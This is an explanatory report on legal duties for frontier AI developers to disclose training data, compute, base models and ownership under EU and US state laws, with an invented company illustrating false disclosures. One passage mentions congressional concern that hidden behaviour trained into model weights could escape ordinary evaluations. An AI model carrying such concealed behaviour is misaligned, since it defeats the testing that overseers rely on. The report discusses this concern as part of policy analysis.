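# Provenance and Transparency Requirements for Frontier AI Developers, and Liability for False Disclosures

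## What an AI model's origins are and why governments ask about them

The origins of an AI model are the data its developer trained it on, the computing and methods used in training, any earlier model it started from, and the people or companies that own the developer. For years developers decided how much of this to disclose. The European Union and several American states have since required them to disclose parts of it, and federal officials in Washington are considering further requirements. A statement of origin is anything a developer says about these matters, whether in a press release or a signed filing.

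People easily confuse this duty with a separate one on AI-generated images and text. The separate duty took effect in the EU on 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). Under it, chatbots must make clear to users that they are AI, and AI-generated images and text must carry a label, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026). These labels concern a model's output, so a company could label every picture its system produces without disclosing what data it used to build the system or who its largest shareholder is.

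### How a developer makes a model

Developers start building a language model by gathering text from web crawls, books, code and other sources. They then clean it with software that strips out menus and boilerplate, deletes duplicates, and filters for quality and toxicity. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of modern collections in the trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some of the text is synthetic, meaning a model generated it.

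Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a large network of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. Training software runs a stretch of text through the network, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Repeating this over the whole collection gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language. The weights determine how the finished model behaves, so anyone with a copy of them effectively has the model.

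A pretrained model does little more than continue text, so the developer trains the same weights further on smaller, more selective material. This may be example answers, people's judgements of which of two answers is better, or automatic rewards for code that runs and correct mathematical answers.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, describes six models that the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in November 2026. The largest has about 375 billion weights. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, which used most of the computing. A middle phase of about 1.9 trillion tokens let it handle longer documents. The team then trained five specialist versions for search, tool use and other work, merged their weights into a single model in a few minutes, and finished by training it on example answers. Everything after the middle phase took 13.3 days.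 Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the project's pretraining text were synthetic.

The last step is release, when a developer can either keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to them or publish them. A model has open weights if anyone can download them. Open weights alone reveal little about a model's origins, because the download is a file of numbers (758 gigabytes for the largest K2 model) from which nobody can read a list of training sources. Along with the weights, the K2 Team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 snapshots of the models taken during training, the logs of 58 training runs, and the code. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that commercial developers seldom publish every element, because they want to keep a competitive edge.

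### Base models, derived models and distillation

Many developers skip the expensive pretraining stage and instead change the weights of an already trained model, called the base model. The result is a derived model. (Engineers also call any model fresh from pretraining a "base model," so the term needs careful use in a contract or a filing.) Pretraining a large commercial model may take months, by the textbook's estimate, while adapting one to a narrow task takes minutes to hours. Judging by the K2 Team's 13 days, a general-purpose product probably takes much longer than that, but the developer still saves a lot of time.

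Further training is one way to derive a model from another. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also count quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision to save memory, and they contrast derived models with those trained independently from scratch. A model that copies only another's design is not derived in this sense. For three of its models, the K2 Team adopted the number of layers, the width and other dimensions of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but pretrained its own weights from scratch. A reader who compared only the specifications might wrongly conclude that these models were derived from Alibaba's.

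Distillation is harder to classify. The developer sends questions to another model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model on the answers. It does not copy the other model's weights, so the new model is not derived from the other one, and the developer could truthfully say that it started from scratch. But the answers are training data, and a full account of the data would have to include them. Using a larger model to write training examples is ordinary practice. The political dispute is over whether developers have permission to do so. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest the outputs of American models.

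### What a developer can misstate

Statements about a model's origins fall into four kinds. The table gives a false statement of each kind from Northmere, an invented company that sells a model called Heron.

| Subject | What it covers | Invented false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, licences, synthetic text, outputs of other companies' models | Northmere states that it trained Heron only on licensed books. Its engineers also used a library of pirated ones. |
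| Computing and training process | Number of operations, hardware, dates, stages, methods | Northmere reports 8 × 10^25 operations. Its logs show 1.4 × 10^26. |
| Base model | Whether the weights started from an earlier model, and which | Northmere states that it trained Heron from scratch. It started from another company's open weights. |
| Owners | Shareholders, including beneficial owners, who ultimately own a stake that someone else holds on paper | Northmere states that its founders own all the shares. One founder holds 40 per cent on behalf of a foreign fund. |

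The computing figure matters because the state laws on frontier models begin to apply at 10^26 operations, and Northmere's false number would put Heron outside them. The four subjects are also independent of one another. For example, knowing who owns a developer is not enough to know what its model started from. The American company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model.

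A developer can also mislead without saying anything untrue. The statement "We trained Heron on our own servers with our own data" might be accurate about the last two weeks of work, but it is misleading because most readers would take it to mean that no earlier model was involved. An omission is silence about a fact, as when Heron's documentation doesn't mention a base model. Silence is generally a breach only if a rule required the missing fact, or if leaving it out makes what the company did say misleading. The exact wording of a duty therefore matters more for omissions than for outright falsehoods.

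A statement is materially false if it is untrue and important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on it. A release date that is wrong by a day would rarely qualify, but a false claim to have trained a model from scratch could decide a government purchase.

Real statements are often harder to classify than Northmere's. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, 2026). It is unclear whether "US-origin" includes a model that an American company derived from a Chinese base. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, said in the same story that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. If the retraining began with Qwen's weights, the result is still a derived model, however thorough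 the retraining was.

### Why governments ask

The American state laws are concerned first with safety. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced models, targets catastrophic risk, which it defines by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of such models. A model's origins matter to safety because the amount of computing used to train it is a rough guide to what it can do, and because a derived model inherits much of its base model's behaviour, including its faults.

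The EU's interest in training data has more to do with copyright. The EU's AI Act makes developers publish a summary of their training content to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights, according to *Recital 107*, one of the Act's opening explanatory paragraphs (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright suit by authors.

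Security is the main concern in Washington. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that an open-weight model can pass through several hands, be renamed and modified, and end up in a product with nothing to show where it began. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees' inquiry covered the models' origin, data and training, and possible unauthorised distillation. One worry is that customers' data will reach a foreign company. A business can largely deal with that by running an open-weight model on computers it controls; Airbnb says it uses only approved American service providers. The other worry is that unwanted behaviour has been trained into the model's weights, where it remains wherever the model runs. The committees add that ordinary evaluations may miss such behaviour, which is their best argument for asking about a model's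 origin as well as testing it. The argument is limited, because a model's origin shows who had the opportunity to train in such behaviour but not whether they did.

Governments are also customers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned technology from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). An agency can apply such an order to a contractor's software only if it knows which model the software uses, and it may not know. Reuters found in September 2026 that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. The House report's 12 recommendations include a sourcing standard for models, an "AI bill of materials" (an inventory of the AI components in a product) and a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal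 contract work (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

The Trump administration has discussed a broader measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear in November 2026 whether the idea had much support. The measure would apply to businesses that use a model, whereas the state and EU laws apply mainly to those that develop one.

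Finally, governments ask about a model's origins to learn whom to hold responsible. If Heron causes harm, the fault may lie in Northmere's own training or in a base model from another company, and the person with the power to change Northmere's conduct may be an investor not named in any public document. A regulator that had not been told the names of the base model and the owners would have to identify both before it could assign responsibility. Hu and colleagues make a related point about the base model's developer, who has spent heavily on training and wants to be able to detect unauthorised copies.

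### From model cards to legal duties

Written accounts of a model's origins began as a voluntary practice among researchers. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that each model come with a short standard document, called a model card, partly so that policymakers would know what questions to ask. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) summarises the proposal's nine sections, which include the model's version, its licence, the parties responsible for it and a description of its training data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed similar documentation for data, with questions about why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it.

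The practice spread unevenly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to the method, because the researchers rewrote the items for 2025 and had to gather the information on six companies themselves. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

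California's legislature drew a similar conclusion. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The statute still builds on the older practice of publishing model cards by allowing developers to put the required information in one.

Legal duties of disclosure take three forms. A company may have to publish information, normally on its website, file it with a regulator, often in confidence, or keep records and produce them only if an authorized official asks. SB 53 uses all three. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model. The largest must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the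 removed information for five years.

Each form has its own weakness. Published accounts tend to be general because competitors read them, and the EU asks only for a summary of training content partly to protect trade secrets. But some readers know things that a regulator does not. A novelist, for example, might recognise a source that contains her books. The EU relies on such readers to some extent. Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office, which enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models, checks that the summary exists but does not go through the training data work by work. A filing can hold more detail, but few people see it. Records hold the most detail but are useful only if somebody asks for them in time. If Northmere published a single line about "web text, licensed books and code", filed a list of its hundred largest sources, and kept a log of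 every download, the pirated library might appear only in the log.

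## Working out which company must disclose

Many AI developers have none of these duties. Each law's definitions determine which companies do, so anyone who suspects a missing disclosure has to check them. California, New York and Illinois share a template that covers only the largest training runs. The EU's AI Act has much lower computing thresholds and no revenue test for model developers, so it reaches many more companies.

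### The tests in California, New York and Illinois

Under the state laws, whether a company must disclose depends first on its model. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A system that can only forecast the weather is not covered, however much computing its training took. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this definition almost word for word.

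A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, which may be months before release. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Publishing a model's weights therefore counts as deployment, and none of the three laws exempts open-weight models.

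The next test is revenue. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who, directly or through intermediaries, controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A frontier developer with $40 million in sales is therefore a large one if its parent company takes in $5 billion. The definitions set no percentage at which a shareholding amounts to control, so it may be hard to tell whether an investor with a big minority stake is an affiliate. The Illinois law counts the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates, although the Springfield Business Journal described it as covering models that generate more than $500 million a year.

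A company's duties depend on its size. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each model and report serious safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, in New York and Illinois, file a statement that names its main owners. New York originally defined large developers by computing, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment substituted California's revenue figure. As a result, a start-up with billions in investment but few sales escapes the heavier duties, even if it trains one of the largest models in the world. The revenue test also applies with a delay, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028.

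The location of a company's headquarters matters little. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), California and Illinois set no minimum amount of activity in the state, while New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there. Illinois does tie one duty to activity in the state, requiring a large developer to have a disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. A model that anyone in the country can use online will normally meet all these tests.

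The laws have few exemptions. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, which excludes public agencies. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

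The duties start on different dates:

| Law | Duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers' duties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers' duties | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Most duties, including transparency reports, incident reports and the disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
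| Illinois SB 315 | Risk framework and yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028 |

A company that first becomes a large developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the Illinois audit duty begins. Because the Illinois duties start on different dates, a large developer releasing a model during 2027 must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have a framework. The one it already needs in California will probably suffice.

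By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Any change would need legislation.

### The tests in the European Union

The AI Act applies to the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act defines "general-purpose" only in broad terms. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the state threshold, and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This test is only an indication. The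 Act's rules for general-purpose models don't cover a model that used 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech, but they do cover an unusually versatile model that used fewer than 10^23. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", and its provider must take further steps to assess and reduce that risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A notification may therefore be due before training ends. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for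 that amount of computing, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. It may supply the model as a download, through a cloud service, or inside a chatbot or phone app. Using a model only inside the company also counts as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. If a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the developer, not the repository's host, is the provider.

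Working out which company must disclose is harder when a product contains another company's model. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another non-EU company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. The developer is normally the model's provider. But if it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the app's seller becomes the provider. The seller then has to account for the training of a model it did not train, so it needs to check the developer's terms before launch.

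A provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative's tasks include keeping a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, supplying information to the AI Office and cooperating with it. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the mandate and inform the AI Office. The AI Office can therefore request the documents from someone in the EU even when all of the provider's staff are elsewhere.

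The Act relaxes some duties for open-source models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of such a model does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. It does not need an authorised representative either. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data because, according to the guidelines, an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data.

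To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or requires a separate agreement from companies with more than a certain number of users. Charging for the model also disqualifies it, as does offering it only on the provider's own website behind a fee or advertising. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developers of the largest open-weight models have the same duties as everyone else.

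### When one company modifies another's model

All three state laws count the computing used for "the original training run" together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, also reads the threshold as including both. This is simple to apply when one company does all the training, but the definitions leave open whether a second company that continues the training is a frontier developer.

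In California and New York, whoever trains a frontier model is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing on it to meet the threshold. On a narrow reading, only the operations that this person ran count, so if one company trained a base model and a second trained it further, they could produce a frontier model without either being a frontier developer. On a broad reading, the base model's computing counts towards the second company's total, since the threshold includes the original training run.

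The purpose of the laws supports the broad reading, because a model is just as dangerous if two companies shared the training. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. But under the broad reading, a small company that spent an afternoon fine-tuning a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might become a frontier developer. The word "material" excludes trivial changes, but the laws don't specify how much modification is material. The narrow reading also gives more weight to the words "the person has used".

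Illinois omits those words. Its definition covers a person who trains "a frontier model using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This wording fits the broad reading better, though a company could still argue that it refers only to the company's own training. Given the uncertainty, a company close to the threshold would be prudent to count the computing power used to train the base model in all three states. That may be difficult if the base model's developer has not published the figure, and the state laws provide no substitute.

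The EU guidelines are more precise. They treat a company that modifies another's model as the provider of the result only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The threshold is relative because the same training takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed number would be stricter on companies that modify large models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will cross it only "in exceptional circumstances". These rules don't apply when a provider modifies its own model, because the guidelines treat all of its later training as part of the same model.

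A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a substitute. If the base model has systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A modifier that becomes a provider has lighter duties than the original developer. Its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. But if the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

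### A worked example

Suppose that an invented company, Aldwick, trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights under an open licence. Northmere, the invented company described earlier, trains that model for another 3 × 10^25 operations and sells the result, Heron 2, in the three states and the EU. The state laws depend on the total:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

This is above 10^26, so Heron 2 is a frontier model if Aldwick's computing counts. The EU guideline depends on the added share:

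(3 × 10^25) ÷ (8 × 10^25) = 37.5 per cent

This is above a third, so Northmere is the provider of Heron 2. The divisor must be the computing used for the original model. If Northmere divided by the total instead, it would get 27 per cent and wrongly conclude that it was not a provider.

Aldwick has no duties under the state laws, because its own model is below 10^26. In the EU it is the provider of a model with systemic risk, and its open licence does not exempt it.

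Now suppose that Northmere hides Aldwick's model and claims to have trained Heron 2 from scratch with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its legal duties still depend on what it really did, but a regulator that believed the claim would see a different picture:

| Law | If Northmere discloses the base model | If a regulator believes the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | A frontier developer on the broad reading; outside the law on the narrow one | Outside the law on either reading |
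| Illinois | The same, with a stronger case for the broad reading | Outside the law on either reading |
| EU | Provider of a modified model with systemic risk; documents only its own modification | Provider of a new model with systemic risk; documents all the training |

So Northmere has something to gain from the lie in the states. On the broad reading, it would appear to escape the laws entirely, including the heavier duties of a large developer if its revenue were above $500 million. Its claim might not be very credible, since Heron 2 would probably perform better than a model trained with so little computing. Northmere could make the claim more plausible by saying that it performed all 1.1 × 10^26 operations itself, but then it would be admitting that it was a frontier developer.

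In the EU, the same lie would create more work for Northmere. The 3 × 10^25 operations are above the systemic-risk threshold on their own, and Northmere would have to document a complete training run, inventing the details it lacks, including those about data that only Aldwick has seen.

With smaller numbers, a company could gain from concealment in the EU as well. If Aldwick had used 2 × 10^25 operations and Northmere had added 8 × 10^24, or 40 per cent of that, Northmere would be the provider of a model with systemic risk. If Northmere claimed to have started from scratch, its 8 × 10^24 operations would fall below 10^25, and the extra duties would seem not to apply. It could also claim the open-source exemption if it released the weights on suitable terms. An official checking whether a company is below a threshold therefore needs to know what the model started from as well as how much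 computing the company used.

### Whether federal law will override the state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. No federal statute had done so when Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that month that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York law. The firm thought the Illinois law was more exposed to a challenge because of its yearly audit requirement.

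Federal policy at that point consisted mainly of an executive order of 2 June 2026, which gives several departments and agencies a more active role in dealing with AI risks and favours voluntary cooperation with companies. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat had released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", an early text for comment with no legal force. DLA Piper reports that the draft would have the federal government license and oversee organisations that audit the developers of large frontier models.

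The main arguments for a single national rule are cost and consistency. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe "an emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. A developer has 15 days to report a safety incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It must renew its disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Small differences in wording could make Northmere a frontier developer in Illinois but not in California. California and Illinois accept the argument for uniformity within their own borders, since both bar local governments from making their own rules on the subject.

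The case for state action is that Congress has not acted. Before signing SB 315, Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling to. The bill had wide support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The three laws are so similar that DLA Piper sees a de facto national standard emerging, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model. Because developers must publish much of the information online, people in the other 47 states can read it too.

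The complaint about a patchwork is therefore weaker for these laws than it might be for state AI laws in general, although the Illinois audit adds a substantial cost. If a federal statute replaced the state duties with equivalent ones, the public would lose little and developers would have one set of forms. If it only cancelled the state laws, most of the disclosures they require would become voluntary again.

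The state laws also allow federal standards to replace some or all of their requirements, even if Congress does not override those laws. California and New York can let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of its whole law, but only if the standard includes equivalent independent audits. A developer following a federal standard would still have to publish its transparency reports under the California and New York laws.

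## Documenting how a model was trained and developed

The EU's AI Act requires the most detail about how a developer made its model, but most of that detail goes only to officials and business customers. California's separate statute on training data, AB 2013, covers far more developers than SB 53 does. The transparency reports under the three state frontier laws mostly cover topics other than how the model was made.

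### The EU's technical file

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider to keep a technical file for the authorities, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical file. It begins with a general description: the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of weights, types of input and output, and licence. The provider must then explain how it developed the model, including:

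- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- the type and origin of the data, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and the number of data points
- the number of computing operations, the training time and the energy used

Providers of models with systemic risk add their evaluation results to the file, along with details of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers keep the file up to date but hand it over only if the AI Office or a national authority requests it.

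Annex XII lists what a provider must tell companies that build on its model. This includes the type and origin of the training data and how the provider cleaned it, but the annex doesn't mention computing or training methods. A company putting Northmere's Heron into an app could therefore find out that Northmere used web text, but the annex wouldn't entitle it to know how many operations the training took.

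The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two annexes. Each entry shows who may see the answer. For example, the AI Office gets the number of weights to two significant figures, while companies building on the model get only a range. Under "model dependencies", a provider names any general-purpose model that it modified to make its own. Neither annex expressly mentions base models, but a provider that used one would find it hard to describe the training honestly without mentioning it.

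Companies that sign the code promise to keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Both must still give the authorities all the information listed in Annex XI, but they can choose their own format.

### The EU's public summary

The public summary follows a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The provider identifies itself and the model, names any general-purpose model it modified, and gives the size of the training data in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in that band could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another.

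The summary then lists the data sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web pages, users' data, synthetic data and anything else. The provider must name the large public datasets. It must also list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider also names the general-purpose models on the market that generated its synthetic data, so the summary is one of the few public documents in which a developer has to disclose distillation. The final part covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

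The list of domains is more useful to big publishers than to individuals. A novelist with a small website probably wouldn't find it on the list, even if Northmere had copied every page. A pirated library is large, so its domain would probably be listed if Northmere's crawler had taken the books from a website. If an engineer had obtained the books by file sharing, they might appear only in a general description of other sources.

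Providers must publish the summary by the time they place the model on the market. Those with models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. If the provider of an older model can't recover some of the information despite its best efforts, it may leave that information out, but it must state and justify the omission in the summary.

### California's training-data law

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that a developer makes available to Californians, including free systems and those released since January 2022. As Popular AI explained in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It does exempt systems used solely for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal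 entity. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system, which can include fine-tuning it, also counts as a developer.

The developer must post documentation on its website covering 12 topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, which may be a range
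- whether the data includes copyrighted or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
- when it collected the data, whether it is still collecting, and when it first used the data
- whether it used synthetic data

California's AB 2013 calls for a "high-level summary" but doesn't define "high-level", according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). A developer could arguably comply with a page of general descriptions.

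The law also leaves out the base model. In AGORA's copy, the duty covers data "used by the developer" to train the system. If Northmere fine-tuned Aldwick's model, it could argue that it had to describe only its own fine-tuning data. It would have to disclose its use of synthetic data, but the 12 topics don't expressly include the name of the model that generated the data. A regulator might reply that if a dataset consists of another company's outputs, that company is its source.

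### What the state transparency reports contain

The state frontier laws do not require developers to include anything in their transparency reports about how they made the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists seven required items for New York: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives essentially the same list for Illinois, and both laws follow California's.

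Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework. The framework covers how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, tests its safeguards, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and governs its internal use of models. A developer could complete both documents without mentioning a dataset or a base model.

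Readers can still learn a little about how a model was trained. When a company publishes a report because SB 53 requires one, it implicitly acknowledges that its model took more than 10^26 operations to train. A risk assessment may also mention that the developer removed certain material from the training data. Because all three states let developers put the required items in a model card, the same document often contains voluntary information about training. Illinois encourages developers to match the industry's best practice but doesn't require it.

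The omission is odd even if safety is the laws' only purpose. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the California data law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Without information about the training data, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed that data.

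The table compares the required contents of each document.

| Document | Who sees it | Data | Computing | Training method | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file | Authorities, on request | Yes, in detail | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the code's form |
| EU information for companies building on the model | Those companies | Type, origin and cleaning | No | No | Yes, in the code's form |
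| EU public summary | Everyone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| California AB 2013 documentation | Everyone | Yes | No | Only how the developer processed data | No |
| State transparency report | Everyone | No | No | No | No |
| State safety framework | Everyone | No | No | No | No |

### Assembling the file

A developer selling in both the EU and California can meet these duties from one internal file by giving different extracts to different readers. The engineers should build the file as they work, because nobody can reconstruct much of it afterwards.

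The core of this documentation is a dated inventory of the data. For each dataset, Northmere should record the source, the owner, the date it obtained the data, the collection period, the number of items and the filters it applied. It should also store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. For web pages, Northmere needs to record the amount of text from each domain, because the EU list depends on it, and keep a copy of each site's instructions to crawlers from the day of the visit.

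Companies often download data they never use, so the inventory should distinguish the data Northmere collected from the data its training software read. Northmere should also save each website's licence terms as they stood on the day of the download, along with any contract and invoice, because a link to the terms is weak evidence if the owner later rewrites them.

Training logs record each run: the settings, the software version, the number of chips, the start and end times, the number of tokens and the weights from which the run began. They also let the company calculate the computing total in two ways. The first uses the model's size:

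operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

If Heron has 1 trillion weights and Northmere trained it on 23 trillion tokens, the result is about 1.4 × 10^26. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and then only that part counts.) The second method uses the hardware:

operations ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

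Running 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 per cent of that rate for 200 days again gives about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Northmere's false figure of 8 × 10^25 would imply about 13 trillion tokens or 116 days of training, so Northmere would also have to falsify its records of tokens and training time to make the figure believable.

The total also depends on what the law counts. The Commission's guidelines include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, while the state definitions refer only to the training run and later modifications. A developer may therefore have two correct totals for the same model, and it should keep the calculations behind both.

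Developers also save snapshots of the weights during training so that they can restart after a failure. The early snapshots are the most useful for documenting a model's origins because they can show it developing from random numbers, but companies have little engineering reason to keep them once training ends. Fifty snapshots the size of the K2 Team's largest model would take up about 38 terabytes, which would cost little to store compared with the cost of training.

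Finally, Northmere needs a record of every model that generated training data. The record should include the model's name and version, the company that supplied it, the account used, the dates, the terms of service at the time, the questions sent and the number of answers kept. Northmere needs the same record for models that graded answers or filtered text. Suppliers of training data should provide equivalent records, since a contractor hired to write examples by hand may have used a chatbot.

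If parts of the file are missing, Northmere may be unable to prove a statement even though it is true:

| True statement | Gap that makes it hard or impossible to prove |
|---|---|
| "We trained Heron from scratch." | Northmere deleted the early snapshots and the starting settings. |
| "We downloaded the pirated library but never trained on it." | Northmere listed what it downloaded but not what the training software read. |
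| "Our licence allowed this use." | Northmere saved only a link, and the terms have changed. |
| "We did not train on outputs from other companies' models." | A contractor supplied examples without recording how its staff wrote them. |
| "Training took 9 × 10^25 operations." | Northmere kept the log of the main run but not those of later fine-tuning. |

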